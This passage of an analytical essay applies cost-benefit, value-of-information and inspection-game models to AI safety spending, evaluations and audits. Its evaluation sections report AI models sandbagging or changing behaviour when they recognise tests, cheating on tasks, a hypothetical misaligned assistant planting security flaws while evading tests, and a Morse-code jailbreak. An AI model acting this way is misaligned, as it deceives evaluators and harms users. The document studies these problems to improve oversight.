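Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, had already found counterexamples to the ceiling in a different way. According to Willemson, Hausken dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns and used other curves, including one on which early spending does little and later spending does more. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, accepts both sets of counterexamples and notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended the ceiling to many other functions.

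Start-up costs raise the ceiling too. Gordon and Loeb assume the company already has some security staff and systems, so even a small sum buys some protection. If a company facing a $10 million expected loss must first spend $1 million to set up a team, the ceiling rises from 37 to 47 per cent. Many organisations new to AI probably face such start-up costs.

In the original model, the chance of an attack is fixed, but someone trying to misuse an AI system may look at its defences before deciding whether to attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The defender may then do best to spend up to the entire potential loss, and a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can switch the best policy from spending heavily to spending nothing.

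### Harm to other people

In Gordon and Loeb's model, L is the company's own loss. If a developer bears only $1 million of a $10 million expected loss, its spending ceiling is $368,000, while the ceiling for a regulator counting everyone's losses is $3.68 million.

The gap in actual spending can be wider than the gap in ceilings. In the table row where each $1 million removes 63 per cent of the remaining loss, the best total is $2.3 million when everyone's losses are counted. A developer counting only its own $1 million loss would spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves it no more than a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version of the model that adds the harm to outside organisations and individuals. For AI, including that harm could easily matter more than the exact value of the ceiling.

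### Applying the ceiling to AI agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the ceiling to companies that use AI agents. It recommends that they spend no more than a third of the agents' expected harm on human review, automatic shut-offs and record-keeping combined, and it describes a company that spends more as "over-insuring".

The book's own model of human review contradicts this. In the model, each unreviewed action causes more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows, because errors spread. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year and each review costs $1. With the book's ratios for a medium-stakes agent, the harm would be $2 million if nobody reviewed anything. Under the book's formula, about 92 per cent of actions should be reviewed. This costs $917,000, or 46 per cent of the unreviewed harm, and leaves $75,000 of harm.

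A company that kept to the one-third limit would spend $667,000 on review and suffer $400,000 of harm, so its total cost would be $75,000 higher. The limit fails here, as it does in Willemson's example, because reviewing every action removes all the harm at a finite cost, and the last reviews remove a large percentage of the remaining harm.

The numbers are illustrative, and the book acknowledges that nobody has estimated its model's parameters. But the example still shows that spending above the ceiling is not necessarily wasteful. Some spending below it can be wasteful too. Buying all six controls in the earlier example would cost just 14 per cent of the expected loss, but the money for documentation would still be badly spent.

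### A billion-dollar loss

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophes. They assume a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, and they consider this assumption unrealistic for immense losses.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two equally priced controls. Common small harms cost $2 million every year, and the "everyday control" would halve them. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 billion, and the "disaster control" would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000.

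- Everyday control: saves $1 million a year
- Disaster control: $1 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/5,000) = $0.8 million a year in expectation

Expected loss favours the everyday control. For a regulator overseeing a thousand such companies, that may well be the right choice. If disasters strike the companies independently, there will be about one a year without the disaster control, and the savings will be close to their averages: $1 billion a year from everyday controls and $800 million from disaster controls. The argument is weaker if the companies all rely on the same AI model, because one fault could then cause many disasters at once. It is weaker still for a single company that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt.

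Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1 per cent.

| Years counted | Average loss with the everyday control | Average loss with the disaster control |
|---|---|---|
| All | $2.0m | $2.2m |
| Worst 5% | $21m | $6m |
| Worst 1% | $101m | $22m |
| Worst 0.01% | $1,001m | $1,002m |

The disaster control wins by a wide margin when the measure covers the worst 5 or 1 per cent of years. This measure suits a decision-maker who could not recover from a disaster, and unlike one based only on the threshold of the worst 1 per cent, it includes how bad outcomes get beyond that threshold. However, it is hard to choose how many years to count. In the worst 0.01 per cent of years, the disaster happens whichever control the company buys, so the measure does not reflect the disaster control's effect in making disasters rarer. The estimate also rests on the outcomes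 with the least data.

A hard risk cap is simpler. A regulator might require that the chance of a $1 billion loss stay below 1 in 2,000 a year and let the company minimise expected loss within that limit. The everyday control leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000, which is above the limit, so the company must buy the disaster control, even though its expected loss is then $0.2 million a year higher. A cap is attractive because nobody can accept a higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for savings elsewhere, and everyone knows the limit in advance.

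But under a cap, reducing a risk from 1 in 2,001 to 1 in a million counts for nothing, and the cap would still require the disaster control if it cost $50 million a year. Someone also has to estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened, and a company benefits from an estimate just below the limit. Capping each system's risk separately doesn't limit the total risk either. A hundred independent systems, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster a year, have nearly a 5 per cent chance of at least one disaster a year.

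### When experts disagree about the odds

So far the probability of disaster has been a known 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead that three experts put it at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, and that the disaster control removes four-fifths of the risk in each case. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without deciding which expert is right. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option if a given expert is right, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

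| Chance of disaster before controls | Saving from the disaster control | Regret from buying the everyday control | Regret from buying the disaster control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.08m | $0 | $0.92m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.8m | $0 | $0.2m |
| 1 in 200 | $4m | $3m | $0 |

The everyday control saves $1 million in every case. Its largest regret is $3 million, compared with $0.92 million for the disaster control, so the rule picks the disaster control.

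The rule is useful when there is no good way to weigh the experts. It is also less lopsided than planning only for the worst case, because it counts what a company gives up if the disaster turns out to be very unlikely. But the result depends heavily on the most extreme estimates. If the most pessimistic expert had said 1 in 500, the rule would have favored the everyday control. Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. If there were a third control that saved $4.5 million if the most optimistic expert was right and nothing otherwise, minimax regret would favor the everyday control instead.

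The company would also choose the disaster control using ordinary expected loss if it gave the three experts' estimates equal weight. The average probability would then be about 1 in 490, and the disaster control would save about $1.6 million a year. Part of the problem with using expected loss for rare disasters is therefore the use of a single best guess for the probability, which ignores the chance that the true probability is much higher.

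### Dividing computing power at a leading AI developer

A catastrophe is harder to price when it is a permanent loss of human control over AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) avoids setting a price by modelling a regulator that minimises the probability of catastrophe while capping how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, the developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Danger grows with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. At the starting rate, about eight months of safety research halves that danger.

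If this division doesn't change, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and doesn't present it as an estimate. If customers can lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months, a constant division can put 14.8 per cent of computing power into safety research, which lowers the probability to 57.7 per cent. Using more of it early works better, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger and customers lose less while the models are still weak. The best schedule starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and lowers the probability to 51 per cent.

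| Customer service given up | Probability of catastrophe if only customers give up computing power | Probability if capability research can also give it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

Returns diminish in Gan's model, as in the Gordon–Loeb model, but Gan's gives no stopping point because it puts no value on avoiding the catastrophe. Someone has to decide separately whether cutting the probability from 36 to 30 per cent is worth losing another third of customers' service.

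The table assumes that customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also makes customers wait longer for the freed computing power. If customers could use none of it, the delay would do less harm, and some computing power should be taken from capability research even at the 11.5 per cent limit.

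Who should give up computing power depends on the inputs. At the 11.5 per cent limit, if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of computing power instead of 50, it should contribute no matter what customers can use later. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be lower.

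The level of risk depends on other assumptions. The figure for the productivity of safety research rests on a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead, the best schedule lowers it to about 14 per cent, and the same parties should give up computing power. The best constant division leaves a 57.7 per cent probability of catastrophe if the value customers place on extra service grows with the square root of service, but 64.7 per cent if it grows in direct proportion.

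Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a constant division before anyone knows how well safety research works. In ten of the 13 possibilities, safety research does not also speed up capabilities, and this division does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, a regulator who knew in advance that safety research speeds up capabilities could support more of it, and regret reaches 5.9 percentage points at the 11.5 per cent limit.

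A division of resources can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe, because regret compares a choice only with the other choices available and can be tiny when all of them end badly. The main results assume that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues, the division that minimises the largest regret leaves a 99.25 per cent probability of catastrophe.

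## Deciding which evaluations are worth running

The six-control example gave evaluations an effectiveness of 25 per cent, as if they removed harm in the same way as monitoring. But an evaluation reduces harm only when someone acts on the result, so the figure holds only if the developer responds to bad results, for example by delaying the release or adding safeguards.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how evaluations can fail: a test may miss a capability, people may misunderstand the result, or they may understand it but put other priorities first. These failures matter because companies and governments already base major release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

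### What a result is worth

A test's value of information, measured in money, is how much the test lowers the expected cost of the best decision.

In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Releasing a dangerous model would cost $50 million. Delaying the release to fix the model would cost $4 million and would remove the risk. Without a test, the expected cost of releasing is $5 million, so the developer should delay.

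Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10 per cent of safe ones (its false positive rate). The developer delays release if the test flags the model and releases it otherwise.

- Flagged and delayed: (8% + 9%) × $4 million = $0.68 million
- Dangerous but not flagged, so released: 2% × $50 million = $1 million
- Safe and not flagged, so released: no cost

The expected cost falls from $4 million to $1.68 million, so the test is worth up to $2.32 million. All of the gain comes from avoiding unnecessary delays. Without the test, the developer would delay and cause no harm, but with it the expected harm is $1 million. If that harm falls on outsiders, the test benefits the developer but leaves them worse off.

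The value also depends on the size of the possible loss.

| Loss if a dangerous model is released | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | Release | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0 |
| $20m | Release | $2m | $1.08m | $0.92m |
| $50m | Delay | $4m | $1.68m | $2.32m |
| $100m | Delay | $4m | $2.68m | $1.32m |
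| $1bn | Delay | $4m | $4m | $0 |

If releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of $1 billion, the expected cost of releasing a model that the test does not flag is $24 million, because such a model still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. The developer should therefore delay whatever the result. If the loss would be $5 million, the developer should release even a flagged model. The test is worth nothing in either case because its result does not change the decision.

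A better test could still be useful at $1 billion. With the same false positive rate, it would have to catch about 97 per cent of dangerous models before a clean result justified release. A perfect test would be worth $3.6 million, because the developer would delay only the dangerous models. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this amount the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most any test could be worth for this decision. The original test might also help with a different decision, such as how strong the model's safeguards should be.

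### The cost of waiting

If the developer has to wait four weeks for the test result and each week of delay costs $500,000, the delay uses up $2 million of the test's $2.32 million value.

Chemical regulators face a similar problem. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) worked out how to account for delay when valuing a test. They compared two hypothetical toxicity tests, one that costs $5,000 and takes a year, and one that costs $5 million and takes five years but is much more precise. In one scenario, the regulator knows very little about a possibly deadly chemical and will act only when confident that the risk exceeds a set limit. If results were instant, the slow test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. Accounting for the delay lowers the slow test's value to $23.1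 billion and the quick one's to $28.9 billion.

The slow test did better when the regulator already knew more, because the quick test then settled the question much less often. When the risk is clearly very low or very high, both tests lead to the same decision, so the quick test is the better choice because it is cheaper.

Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator that weighs health against the cost of controls and can act without a test. In the scenario with the least prior knowledge, waiting five years was worse than acting immediately. They put the loss at $2.3 billion, though their own figures for the value of the information and the cost of delay imply about $0.4 billion.

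The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* applies the method to one of the agency's own choices, between a new assessment based on a five-day animal study and a traditional one based on a two-year rodent study. The quicker assessment came out ahead in most scenarios. This is a modelled result, and the agency was assessing its own product.

The comparison with AI has limits. People are often already exposed to a chemical while a regulator waits for results, so a slow test allows harm to continue. The same is true of an AI system already in use. But if a developer holds back a new model during testing, the main losses from waiting are sales and useful services.

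Price matters most when there are many things to test. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* found in its examples that making a toxicity test five times cheaper yielded about five times the benefit, because an agency could test more chemicals. This finding probably applies better to the many AI systems in everyday use than to the few most advanced models.

### How much testing EU law can require

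The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the serious risks those models could pose. EU law also requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues explain what this could mean for AI tests. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which enforces the evaluation duties, but they wrote the article in a personal capacity.

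- **Suitable:** the evaluation provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. It should be realistic, able to detect changes in performance, tied to a specific risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
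- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the information. This depends on how risky the model appears and on the provider's size and capacity.

Evaluations can be plotted on a chart by burden and effectiveness. An evaluation cannot be necessary if another is at least as effective and less burdensome. The remaining evaluations form a frontier. The regulator discards any that fall below the minimum level of effectiveness, then chooses from those left. One testing method can appear at several points on the frontier, since using more samples or giving the model better tools makes a test both more effective and more burdensome.

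Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that a malicious user gets an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which pieces of code contain planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. All three have versions on the frontier, so a regulator could justify any of them in the right circumstances. The comparison includes no prices or scores, so it can't show how much more information the more burdensome tests provide.

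Mougan and colleagues leave open how to measure that information. One candidate is value of information, but it depends on the decision being made. Suppose a second test in the release example catches 99 per cent of dangerous models but flags 40 per cent of safe ones. With $50 million at stake, the second test is worth $2.11 million, slightly less than the original. With $1 billion at stake, it is worth $1.16 million and the original is worth nothing.

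One evaluation is at least as good as another for every decision only if the second is equivalent to the first with random noise added. Most pairs of evaluations are not related in that way, so which one is better depends on the decision. A regulator therefore has to say what it would do in response to each result before it can call two evaluations equally effective. It also has to estimate the probability of danger, the possible loss and the cost of delay.

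### Cheap tests first

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, simple tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. For the software example, a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if needed. A model that clearly fails when shown where to look is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger because real attacks are much harder.

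To see how much screening saves, suppose the original test in the release example costs $1 million to run. The developer can first run a screening test for $50,000. On the screening tasks, 95 per cent of dangerous models succeed, but so do 60 per cent of safe ones.

| Plan, with a possible loss of $50m | Expected cost, including tests |
|---|---|
| Delay without testing | $4.00m |
| Screen only, and delay if the model succeeds | $2.84m |
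| Full test only | $2.68m |
| Screen, then run the full test if the model succeeds | $2.41m |

The figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes. If the screen missed only models that the full test would also miss, screening first would save more.

The right plan depends on the price of both tests, and *The Value of Sequential Information* makes this point in general form. An early result informs both the final decision and the decision to pay for another test. In this example, if the full test cost less than about $250,000, the developer should skip the screen. If it cost more than about $1.69 million, the developer should run only the screen and delay any model that succeeds at it.

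Screening works only if failing to find a dangerous capability is good evidence of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release.

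A model might also fail an evaluation on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, read that strong biology results would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that its ethics were probably being tested and answered correctly. If a dangerous model sandbagged the screening test, the developer would release it without running the full test.

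### How many audits or samples to take

A similar question arises when auditors can examine only some of an organisation's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors interview AI researchers about projects that AI systems may have largely carried out. The researchers would have to show, without AI help, that they collectively understand the work. If they failed, the company would pause any release that depends on it, so the audit is designed to affect release decisions.

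If a fraction p of projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen projects all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 25 per cent failure rate, the chance that 17 audited projects all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one failure is about 99 per cent. The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last two extend the calculation to rarer failures.

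| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When failures are ten times rarer, auditors need about ten times as many audits to have the same chance of finding one. Seventeen clean audits are therefore good evidence against widespread failure but weak evidence against occasional failure. If 5 per cent of projects would fail an audit, there would still be a 42 per cent chance of all 17 audits coming back clean.

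Bodkin and colleagues suggest using warning signs, such as a lack of human review, to find rare failures sooner. Suppose 1 per cent of all projects would fail, but 10 per cent of those with a warning sign would. Then 44 audits of projects with the sign would be about as likely to find at least one failure as 459 random audits. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If one team's projects tend to pass or fail together, auditing ten of them reveals less than auditing ten projects from different teams. Bodkin and colleagues would still choose some projects at random to track trends, and random audits can also catch failures that give no warning.

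The same arithmetic applies to a model's answers, which can vary when a question is repeated. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 5 per cent of the time has a 14 per cent chance of producing one in three tries and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave about 90 safety prompts to four small or older models. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts with many samples per prompt than with three. After about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, further samples added little precision.

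Even precise results are useful only if they could change a decision. In Broadwater's tests, Gemma 3N failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on which of three definitions of failure was used. GPT-OSS-20B did better under all three, so more samples would probably not help someone choosing between the two on safety alone. But anyone who needs to know how many failures to expect from GPT-OSS-20B would still have to settle on a definition, because the estimate ranges from about 1,300 to 7,800 per 100,000 answers.

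### When models recognise the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Kovařík and colleagues show what can happen when it doesn't. In their invented example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it passes them all. There is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means it would deliberately write code with security flaws.

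| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it passes all the tests | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of tasks, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Can't recognise tests, but chooses how often to sabotage | 37% | 27% |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant does best by sabotaging about one task in 1,000. If it passes the tests, it plants ten flaws on average over 10,000 uses, so the tests limit the damage even when they miss the problem. In the last row, the company learns nothing about deliberate sabotage.

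Running more tests doesn't always help. If real use sometimes contains a clue that never appears in a test, a misaligned assistant could pass a million tests as easily as a thousand by behaving well until it sees the clue.

A test can also lose much of its value when only some dangerous models recognise it. In the release example with $50 million at stake, suppose half of the dangerous models that the test used to catch now recognise it and hide their capability. The test's sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and its value from $2.32 million to $0.48 million. The test is worth nothing if its sensitivity falls below about 30 per cent.

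Recent models change their behaviour when they recognise tests, but it is hard to say by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Users of the results therefore don't know how far to discount them.

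In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single task and took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Tests also lose value when they become too easy. Once every new model gets full marks, the developer knows the result in advance and learns nothing by running the test. A test that every model fails completely has the same problem.

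### Learning from incidents

Incident reports come from real use, which tests can only imitate. Fixing the problems they reveal can prevent harm directly, and the reports can also improve the next choice of controls.

In the version of the six-control example with two types of failure, the developer assumed that misuse and malfunctions each caused half of the expected loss, and the best set was the audit, incident reporting and monitoring. If a year of reports showed that misuse causes only 45 per cent of the loss, and each control still worked as well against each type, the best set would become incident reporting, evaluations and red teaming. Switching would avoid about $71,000 of harm a year, so the information is worth having but would not by itself justify an expensive reporting system. The reports could also undercount misuse, because people who misuse a system rarely report themselves.

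Incidents can lead developers to revise their risk estimates. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

A lack of reports can also be informative, but only if people would have reported incidents. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI system is faulty. A faulty system would cause six incidents a year on average and a sound one would cause one. If staff report every incident, a year without reports cuts the chance of a fault to about 0.2 per cent. If they report only a tenth of incidents, a year without reports cuts it only to 13 per cent.

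## Models in which the audited organisation reacts

In the calculations so far, audits find problems but don't deter any. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can include deterrence.

### The inspection game

Suppose a firm can save $2 million by skipping safety work that the law requires. The penalty is $20 million, and an audit detects the violation 80 per cent of the time, so a violator that faces an audit can expect to pay $16 million on average. Skipping the work stops being profitable when:

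- Audit chance × 0.8 × $20 million = $2 million, which gives an audit chance of 12.5 per cent

The regulator also has a choice of whether to audit. Suppose an audit costs it $200,000 and a violation causes $5 million of harm, all of which the regulator prevents if it detects the violation. The table shows what each side gains or loses, with the penalty excluded from the regulator's figures.

| | Firm does the work | Firm skips the work |
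|---|---|---|
| Regulator audits | Firm $0, regulator −$0.2m | Firm −$14m, regulator −$1.2m |
| Regulator doesn't audit | Firm $0, regulator $0 | Firm +$2m, regulator −$5m |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the firm does the work, the regulator would rather save the cost of the audit. But if the regulator never audits, the firm skips the work, which makes auditing worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both sides act at random. The regulator audits 12.5 per cent of the time, which leaves the firm with nothing to gain or lose by skipping the work. The firm skips it 5 per cent of the time, so the average harm an audit prevents equals its $200,000 cost.

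If the penalty doubles to $40 million, the regulator needs to audit only 6.25 per cent of the time to keep the firm indifferent. The firm still skips the work 5 per cent of the time, because that rate depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. The regulator saves $12,500 per firm on audits but fails to prevent another $12,500 of harm. Reducing the cost of each audit to $100,000 would do more good, because it would halve the violation rate to 2.5 per cent.

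Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew attention to this result. Deciding whether to speed when police may be on patrol is a game, unlike deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the police can respond to drivers' behaviour and the rain can't. Tsebelis called treating the first kind of decision like the second the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and was criticising an influential argument by the economist Gary Becker. In Spengler's summary, Becker showed that the highest possible penalty with the least possible detection effort deters best, and Tsebelis replied that this holds only if the chance of detection doesn't depend on how often people offend.

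The reply has its own weak points. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objects that a single-round model is wrong because the two sides meet repeatedly. The result also depends on the regulator cutting its audits as soon as violations become rare. If the regulator instead has a fixed team of auditors who carry out the same number of audits whatever they find, higher penalties can deter violations.

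AI developers can create the same game between two models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another, the auditor, to decide when to challenge its answers. Heavier penalties for the solver can improve its answers, but this weakens the auditor's incentive to check them. They therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which cut coding hallucinations by 52 per cent compared with their best alternative. However, training changes a model's behaviour directly, so this is weak evidence about how companies react to fines.

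### Announcing the plan first

The regulator does much better if it can commit to an audit rate before the firm decides whether to do the work, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. If it commits to auditing 13 per cent of the time, skipping the work costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm does the work. The regulator then spends $26,000 per firm on audits and suffers no harm. Without commitment, audits and harm together cost it $250,000 per firm.

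von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this works in a broad class of inspection games. The inspector uses the same inspection rate as it would without commitment, but the other side now obeys the law. Higher penalties also become useful. With a $40 million penalty, the regulator can deter the firm with an audit chance just above 6.25 per cent.

It is difficult for the regulator to keep its promise to audit. When every firm complies, audits find nothing, and the regulator (or the finance ministry that funds it) will be tempted to cancel the next one. Von Stengel suggests using a random device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide whether to audit, with odds that outsiders can verify.

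Commitment also stops deterring violations once the firm can see that the inspections have run out. In one version of von Stengel's model, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period, and the firm can count them. Suppose there is one inspection a year, it always detects a violation, and getting caught costs nine times what a month's violation earns. If the inspector hasn't yet visited, the chance of a visit should rise from 4.8 per cent in the first month to 9.1 per cent in the eleventh, and the visit should be certain in the last. The firm obeys until the inspection and violates in every month after it, which averages 3.1 months of violation a year. A regulator could avoid this by keeping some chance of a second visit.

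*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares announced and unannounced audit policies for a problem specific to AI. People can ask companies to delete their personal data, but an AI model trained on the data still carries its influence. Removing that influence makes the model less accurate, so companies have a reason to do it badly. In the paper's analysis, auditing is more cost-effective when auditors disclose how intensively they will inspect, and in simulations based on real data the companies were better off too. Lin and colleagues also find that auditors may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase, because companies then delete less thoroughly and are easier to catch.

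### Four audits for forty firms

Suppose 40 firms face the choice in the first example and the regulator has enough staff for four audits a year. If it picks firms at random, each has a 10 per cent chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $1.6 million. That is less than the $2 million saving, so all 40 skip the work. The audits detect 3.2 violations on average, and the other violations cause $184 million of harm.

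If the regulator instead picks from a list of 31 firms, each has a 12.9 per cent chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $2.06 million for skipping the work, so all 31 do it. The nine firms left out skip it and cause $45 million of harm, about a quarter as much as before. The list must have fewer than 32 firms, because at 32 the audit chance is exactly 12.5 per cent and the firms are indifferent between doing the work and skipping it.

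The firms need to know who is on the list. If the regulator keeps it secret, each firm again faces a 10 per cent chance of an audit and none does the work. So the regulator has to tell nine firms, in effect, that nobody will check them. Those firms also save $2 million that their safer competitors have to spend, which may help them take business from those competitors. If the list depends on size, a large company might move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary.

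The regulator can limit the damage by choosing which nine firms to leave undeterred. If nine firms would cause only $1 million of harm each, leaving those out would reduce the remaining harm from $45 million to $9 million. The regulator should also consider how much audit capacity it needs to deter each firm. An audit chance of only 3.1 per cent deters a firm that saves $500,000 by skipping the work, so the regulator can deter four such firms with the capacity it would use on one that saves $2 million. This is another knapsack problem, with the required audit chance as each firm's weight and the harm it would cause as its value.

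A fifth audit would let the regulator extend the list to 39 firms and avoid another $40 million of harm. If audits only found problems and deterred nobody, an extra one would avoid at most $4 million.

A list helps only if the regulator can treat firms differently. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an auditor that can tell people apart only by what they claim, such as a benefits agency whose applicants state how much money they have. A regulator would be in a similar position if companies declared their own AI systems' risk tiers. The auditor announces how likely it is to check each kind of claim. Das and colleagues assume that the applicants then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor.

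They find a threshold below which the audit budget is insufficient:

- Threshold = number of applicants × (extra gain from making the most valuable claim rather than the next best ÷ penalty for making it falsely)

At or below this number of audits, it is an equilibrium for every firm to make the most valuable claim, whatever audit plan the budget allows. With 40 firms, an extra gain of $2 million and an average penalty of $16 million per audited violator, the threshold is five audits. With only four, this auditor can't prevent that equilibrium by drawing up a list of firms to audit, because all firms that make the same claim face the same chance of an audit.

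An auditor can do much better by auditing slightly above a deterrence threshold than exactly at it. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, auditing valuable claims exactly 25 per cent of the time guarantees the auditor a payoff of only 0.25, because lying leaves people no worse off at that rate and they may still do it. Auditing just over 25 per cent of the time raises the guaranteed payoff to nearly 1.88.

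Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves an auditor worse off if it commits to the best plan. In their simulations, the auditor did less auditing when penalties were larger. A plan designed for everyone's benefit allowed more false claims than one designed for the auditor's benefit, because preventing the last few can cost more than the losses they cause.

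### Effort moves to what auditors watch

Most developers have more than one risk to reduce. If auditors watch some risks more closely than others, a developer may move its safety effort to those and neglect the rest.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how a developer reacts to an audit that must also protect personal data. The auditor sees statistics about each kind of harm, with random noise added so that nobody can work out an individual's record. It has a limited "privacy budget", and allocating more of it to a statistic makes that statistic more accurate. It also has limited staff to follow up on the results. The developer sees how the auditor divides both resources, then chooses its safety work to reduce its exposure to the audit at the lowest cost.

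In their example, three harms start at the same size, but society cares three times as much about harm A as about B or C.

| | Equal division | Division favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up staff for A, B and C | a third each | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Privacy budget for A, B and C | a third each | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Developer's effort on A, B and C | 0.18 each | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm left in A, B and C | 0.84 each | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
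| Total harm left, with A counted three times | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The observability gap multiplies each remaining harm by its importance and by how far the auditor is from observing it fully. Favouring A cuts the gap by 17 per cent but the weighted harm by only 5 per cent. Most of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from watching A more closely, while the developer does less about B and C. If society cared equally about all three, favouring A would leave total harm about 3 per cent higher than the equal division would.

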